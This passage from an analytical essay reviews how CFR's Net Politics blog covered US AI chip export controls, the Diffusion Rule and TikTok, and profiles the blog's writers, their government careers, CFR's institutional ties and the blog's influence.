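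Feakin also saw two risks in the policy. Beijing might punish countries that cooperated with Washington, as it had restricted Australian trade in 2020, and the controls might speed up Chinese innovation by forcing companies to find their own solutions. The second worry looks well founded. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, August 2026) found that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. That doesn't prove they had caught up in quality, since Beijing was limiting imports of foreign chips.

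### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls on AI chips from a list of rivals to the entire world. Michael C. Horowitz explained the rule that day in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025). It had two competing aims, to reduce paperwork for American companies selling AI abroad and to limit China's access to AI.

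The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, were exempt from most restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were effectively barred. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were investing heavily in AI. The number of chips allowed in this tier depended on the buyer. The limits were measured in units of Nvidia's H100, which Horowitz treated as the most advanced chip of the day.

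| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 chips, which did not count towards any national cap |
| Companies from the US or a close ally that met strict security standards | No cap on the number of chips, but US companies had to keep at least 50 percent of their AI computing power at home, at least 75 percent at home and in allied countries together, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country |
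| Companies from elsewhere that met the same standards | Up to 320,000 chips over two years for use in one country |
| A country's remaining buyers | Up to 50,000 chips |

The exemption let each buyer outside the embargoed group import 1,700 chips a year freely, which is why the administration could expect it to cover most orders. Horowitz instead described the 1,700 chips as the amount that "all countries" outside that group could import freely. The larger caps were meant to let a middle-tier country train a model about twelve months, or one generation, behind the frontier, while keeping the biggest data centres in the United States or allied countries.

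Two further provisions covered access to AI without shipping chips. The first was meant to stop Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from renting American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, which they had been doing legally. The second required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but exempted models whose developers publish the weights. The threshold would rise as open models became more powerful, because there was no point in restricting closed models at a level that open models had already reached.

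Horowitz did not say whether the rule was wise. He reported that Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, objected that the caps would give Huawei most of the world market, as had happened with 5G. He also presented the opposing view that Huawei struggled to make good AI chips in quantity. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that his company could meet the security standards. Horowitz doesn't discuss the possibility that a smaller company might have found them harder to meet.

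Horowitz wrote that the Trump administration would make the final decision because industry had 120 days to comment. Its officials might keep the rule if they cared most about slowing China, or repeal or amend it if they listened to industry. They might keep the cloud provisions even if they rejected the rest.

### From the rule's withdrawal to the chips in Hong Kong

The administration sided with industry. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It also told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The older controls on China stayed in force.

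The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a regulation of November 19, 2026, that removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also revived the attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies companies based in China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) links the rule to the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Horowitz's guess about the cloud provisions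 had come true, but the loophole had stayed open for a long time before the new rule.

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts how the administration in April 2025 halted direct sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 the administration began to consider licences to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory and therefore a better chip than the one Horowitz had used as the benchmark for the frontier a year earlier.

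Few of the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China arrived. Records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list more than 879,000 chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as not shipped. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August.

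Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, as of November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200-generation products to China and had no plans to resume, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

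### TikTok

In *What's Next for TikTok* (December 9, 2024), Segal and Zoë Moore discussed a different kind of restriction, a law that would ban TikTok in the United States on January 19 unless ByteDance sold its US operations. A federal appeals court had just upheld the law. The dispute also involved Chinese export controls, which Beijing had changed in 2020 so that it could block the sale of the app's technology.

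Segal and Moore noted that Trump, who had once tried to ban TikTok but now promised to save it, could ask Congress to repeal the law or tell the Justice Department not to enforce it. They thought the app's fate might depend on a "grand bargain" over tariffs and technology. They expected a mild response from Beijing, which cared less about TikTok than about chip companies and had already blocked the obvious American targets for retaliation. They suggested that Beijing might prefer a non-American buyer, such as the "Japanese giants Rakuten or Shopify", though Shopify is Canadian.

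The Supreme Court ruled against TikTok in January 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025), and Trump then delayed the ban by executive action. The Christian Science Monitor called the legal authority for the delay unclear. A year later, ByteDance handed control of the US app to a joint venture with mostly American owners and kept a minority stake.

### Shared assumptions and missed forecasts

These writers all treat China's technological rise as a strategic problem for the United States, and none argues for a return to open trade in sensitive technology. They also assume that Washington needs its allies' help. They disagree about when the pressure should end. Knake would have lifted it if Beijing accepted common rules. Feakin wanted the United States to extend its lead, which leaves China nothing to gain by changing its behavior. The Diffusion Rule was closer to Feakin's position, since a middle-tier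 country could get more chips by improving its security but China could not.

The more reliable forecasts identified who would make the decision and what that person might want. Horowitz did this for the Trump administration, Segal and Moore did it for Trump himself, and events stayed within the options they had listed. Dudley and Feakin projected trends. War overturned Dudley's projection within two years, and it is too early to tell whether Feakin was right to expect a gap in advanced manufacturing. Nobody built Knake's trade zone, so his theory remains untested.

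None of the posts addressed the possibility that Beijing might reject American chips after Washington had agreed to sell them. Knake's plan and the Diffusion Rule both relied on China wanting access that the United States could grant or refuse. Chinese companies still wanted the chips in late 2026, but their government was willing to make them wait, so the United States has less leverage than these writers assumed.

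## Who wrote for Net Politics, what line they took and how much weight it carried

Adam Segal, Robert K. Knake and Michael C. Horowitz, the main writers for Net Politics, all worked for the US government at some point, which helps explain why so many of the blog's posts on China start from what Washington should do. A larger and more varied group of research associates and guests wrote alongside them.

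One archive page from the blog's busier years lists 15 posts from August 16 to October 11, 2017. Guests wrote eight, Knake and David P. Fidler wrote three each, and Segal wrote one. The page understates Segal's share of the work because it leaves out the weekly roundups he was signing at the time.

### The regular writers

Segal began as a specialist on China and arms control. According to *Adam Segal*, a biography from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he wrote about missile defence, nuclear weapons and Asian security for the Union of Concerned Scientists before he joined CFR. He has been a visiting scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His first book, *Digital Dragon* (2003), was about Chinese high-technology companies, and his second was about how American innovation could meet competition from Asia.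 He turned to conflict in cyberspace in *The Hacked World Order* (2016).

In April 2023 Segal joined the State Department's cyber bureau to lead work on an international strategy for cyberspace and digital policy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he was the bureau's first hire under a special authority from Congress. His move probably explains why Kat Duffy took over signing the roundup.

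Knake came to CFR from the White House's National Security Council, where he had been director for cybersecurity policy. He returned to the White House in 2022 as deputy national cyber director and led the development of the National Cybersecurity Strategy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rob Knake*. His posts in the 2017 list are about practical problems, such as preventing another data breach like the one at Equifax, the credit-reporting company. Fidler, who taught international law at Indiana University, wrote more about rules. In one post he asked how norms for cyberspace would apply if someone had hacked the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that had just collided with a tanker.

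Horowitz is a political scientist who studies how new military technology spreads between countries. He worked at the Pentagon from April 2022 to August 2024, according to his CV from the University of Pennsylvania (2024). He wrote his two Net Politics posts about five months after he left.

| Author | Government job | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Knake | Director for cybersecurity policy, National Security Council | 2011 to 2015 |
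| Knake | Deputy national cyber director, White House | February 2022 to June 2023 |
| Horowitz | Head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, then also deputy assistant secretary of defense | April 2022 to August 2024 |
| Segal | Senior adviser, State Department cyber bureau | April 2023 to June 2024 |

The blog lost two of its regular writers when Knake and then Segal left, which may have contributed to its decline. Their departures can't fully explain it, because the blog still published about one article a week in the two months after Knake left, and it did not recover when Segal came back.

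### Guests and research associates

Some of CFR's own staff wrote under the guest byline. Laskai gives his job as research associate in CFR's Asia Studies program in *What Will the U.S.-China Cyber Relationship Look Like in the Trump Era?*, one of the eight guest posts from 2017. Outsiders therefore wrote at most seven of the 15 posts. Lincoln Davidson, another research associate in that program, also wrote as a guest. Lauren Dudley's first two posts on Huawei in Russia appeared under the guest byline in October 2020, but CFR lists her by name on a post about election security eight days after the second.

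These junior writers did some of the blog's most distinctive work because they followed Chinese-language sources. Davidson wrote about two texts that few American readers would otherwise have come across. *Chinese Cyber Power* began with an essay from the Communist Youth League's website, in which a journalist linked China's power in cyberspace to Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream" of national revival. Another post explained a Chinese official's four rules for being a good internet user.

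Some guests wrote from outside the United States. In *The Implications of India's Right to Privacy Decision*, Arun, a law professor in New Delhi, wrote about a ruling by India's Supreme Court that the constitution protects privacy. Guests also wrote about Brazil's approach to cybersecurity and an African convention on the subject.

### The view from Washington

Most of the writers assumed that American power was good for the internet and that its decline was a problem. In February 2016 the Council on Foreign Relations announced Segal's book with the headline that US influence over cyberspace was "eroding". The posts on AI and chips made the same assumption. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter worried that the Pentagon might lose a decisive advantage, and Tobias Feakin, though Australian, wanted the United States to extend its lead over China.

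Support for an open internet fits this outlook well, since American companies benefit greatly from it. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a July 2016 guest post on why both American parties should oppose data localization, meaning laws that make companies keep data in the country where they collect it. Two months later another guest defended the US government's plan to give up its oversight of the internet's naming system, under the title "We Are Protecting the Internet, Not Giving It to the United Nations". Both positions could be right on their merits. But governments that require local storage often say they want to protect their citizens from foreign surveillance, which was a reasonable worry after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American spying.

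The blog did publish guests who doubted the American case. In March 2016 one asked whether "digital protectionism" was only a label that the US government used for policies it disliked. The Council on Foreign Relations dates that post two days after one in which another guest praised a new data agreement between the United States and the European Union. That August, a third guest proposed a common insurance fund to improve cyber relations between the United States and China.

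Segal was less hawkish than many American writers on China. In *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017), he reported on private talks between American and Chinese specialists in Beijing that January.

The Chinese participants doubted the US government's evidence that Russia had hacked the Democratic Party. Some also thought the American response, which they summed up as expelling a few diplomats and imposing some sanctions, was too weak to deter anyone. Segal noticed "a little schadenfreude" among them as Americans complained about fake news and foreign interference.

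Segal wanted the incoming Trump administration to continue the official dialogue, partly because he thought it had practical value. People had mocked the two governments for taking almost nine months to set up a shared email address for reporting incidents, but the Chinese side said the address had since handled more than 2,000 cases.

Laskai's 2017 guest post went further and included a full translation of an op-ed by Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's internet regulator. Shen advised Chinese negotiators to bargain harder because, he said, Americans responded to goodwill by asking for more. He also objected that Washington wanted to class ordinary intelligence gathering as cybercrime, citing the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Laskai replied that American officials had much the same complaint about the Chinese, and that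 Beijing began disowning a UN consensus on international law in cyberspace almost as soon as it had agreed to it.

Readers could compare Shen's argument with Laskai's reply, which most American commentary on China did not let them do. But Shen had written for a Chinese audience, and the participants in Beijing had spoken off the record. In both posts, an American writer chose which Chinese views to present and could answer them.

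The blog paid much less attention to the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI. No title in the archive lists from 2016, 2017, 2020 or 2025 refers to it. The closest is Knake's October 2020 post on *Burn-In*, a thriller about automation, which he said showed a "robotic future we need to avoid". This omission is unsurprising in the early years, when few foreign-policy writers took the subject seriously. It is harder to excuse in 2025, when the blog ran five posts on AI and its main discussion of dangerous model behaviour was Elbaum and Panter's argument that some of the warnings were "overblown".

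### Segal's later view of advanced AI

By 2026 Segal, the head of the program, was taking the prospect of much more powerful AI seriously. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay CFR published outside the blog, he wrote that superintelligence, an AI better than people in every field, could arrive within three to five years if models kept improving predictably as companies made them larger. He did not treat this as certain, but he thought superintelligence would transform geopolitics and that US strategy had to allow for it.

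Much of the essay is still about competition between states. Segal described a world with two AI powers, in which the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. He doubted that middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states could catch up, especially if AI began to speed up its own development.

The new element is the power of companies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal warned that the leading labs understood their technology better than the officials who might regulate it. A lab with superintelligence could carry out cyberattacks, gain political influence or build new weapons "to seize power". He also criticised the Pentagon for designating Anthropic a supply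 chain risk, apparently to punish the company, after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Segal's advice is surprisingly mild after these warnings. The version of his essay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of American Strategy* (2026) ends with a call for strong relations between government and the labs and for regulation that supports innovation. Good relations would not show officials what a lab's models can do or stop a lab from misusing them. Segal does not propose testing or inspection, which might do so. The July 2026 piece that Duffy co-wrote on a US regulator for AI addressed the problem more directly.

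Segal, too, is concerned with who controls the technology, and he says little about whether anyone can. The same is true of *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey that he, Zoë Moore and two colleagues published that month. More than 350 specialists answered its two main questions, about how widely the most advanced AI would spread by 2035 and how coherent its governance would be. On the spread of AI, 46 percent expected two or three actors to keep the lead and 54 percent expected dozens to catch up. More than 80 percent expected governance to score below 50 on a scale of 100.

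Outside Net Politics, CFR has begun to cover the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026 Connor Martin, a visiting fellow from the Treasury Department, discussed self-improving AI in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, which CFR published as an Expert Take.

### CFR's ties to business and government

Critics have long described CFR as a place where corporate and political elites settle foreign policy among themselves. Laurence Shoup and William Minter made this argument in *Imperial Brain Trust* (1977), and Shoup continued it in *Wall Street's Think Tank* (2015). Both books are about CFR as a whole, and the later one covers the period up to 2014, the year Net Politics began, so neither is much of a guide to the blog's posts.

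The criticism rests on undisputed facts. CFR sells corporate memberships, which it once advertised as "tailored to meet the needs of your organization", and its fellows often move in and out of government. CFR replies that it takes no institutional positions and has no affiliation with the US government. It also publishes an annual report and a list of its corporate members, so readers can check whether a company mentioned in a post is a member.

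This reply addresses the charge that CFR tells its authors what to think, but not the subtler charge that an organisation can produce a consistent outlook simply by choosing people with similar careers. The government jobs in the table above were all under Democratic presidents, and Knake's posts show how such a background might matter. In February 2016, soon after leaving Barack Obama's White House, he wrote that the president's new cybersecurity plan was "more of the same (and that's a good thing)". In July he defended the White House against a claim that it had created a colour-coded alert system. Four years later he was much more critical of the Trump administration's Clean Network program.

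Those posts could reflect loyalty to former colleagues or an expert's steady views. Horowitz, by comparison, explained the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule five months after he left that administration, while it was still in office, and gave the rule's critics a fair hearing.

Knake had advised cybersecurity startups and large companies, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022). There is no evidence that this work affected his posts, but readers would not learn about it from CFR's statement about institutional positions.

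### How much influence the blog had

CFR does not appear to publish readership figures for Net Politics, and nobody seems to have counted how often scholars, journalists or congressional staff cite it. The other evidence of the blog's influence is scattered, and most of it concerns its authors.

In a September 2017 post, Knake proposed treating data leaks like oil spills, for which American law makes the polluter pay. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which he helped to write, called for software makers to bear more liability for insecure products. The ideas are related, and the post shows that he was thinking along these lines years earlier. But many other people had argued for software liability, and Knake would have brought his opinions to the White House whether or not he had written for the blog.

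Segal's team at the State Department produced a strategy in May 2024 built around "digital solidarity" among the United States and its partners, which matches the blog's support for alliances. But the department hired him after two decades of books, task forces and research on China, so his appointment is better evidence of his own reputation than of the blog's.

Ideas from the blog spread within CFR. The first recommendation of the 2022 task force resembled Knake's trade zone, but Segal was the task force's project director, so this was one part of the program influencing another. Outside CFR, the clearest known case of an official promoting a post is Keith Krach reposting Fidler's piece on the Clean Network, which Krach had led. Defense One's *Alex Grigsby* lists several articles by the program's assistant director, including two on American and Russian proposals for rules in cyberspace.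 These articles brought the program's work to a defence audience, but the list does not credit Net Politics.

The biography of Segal in ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, includes the blog in his current work. CISAC's biography lists his books, four task force reports and the newspapers that have published him, but not the blog.
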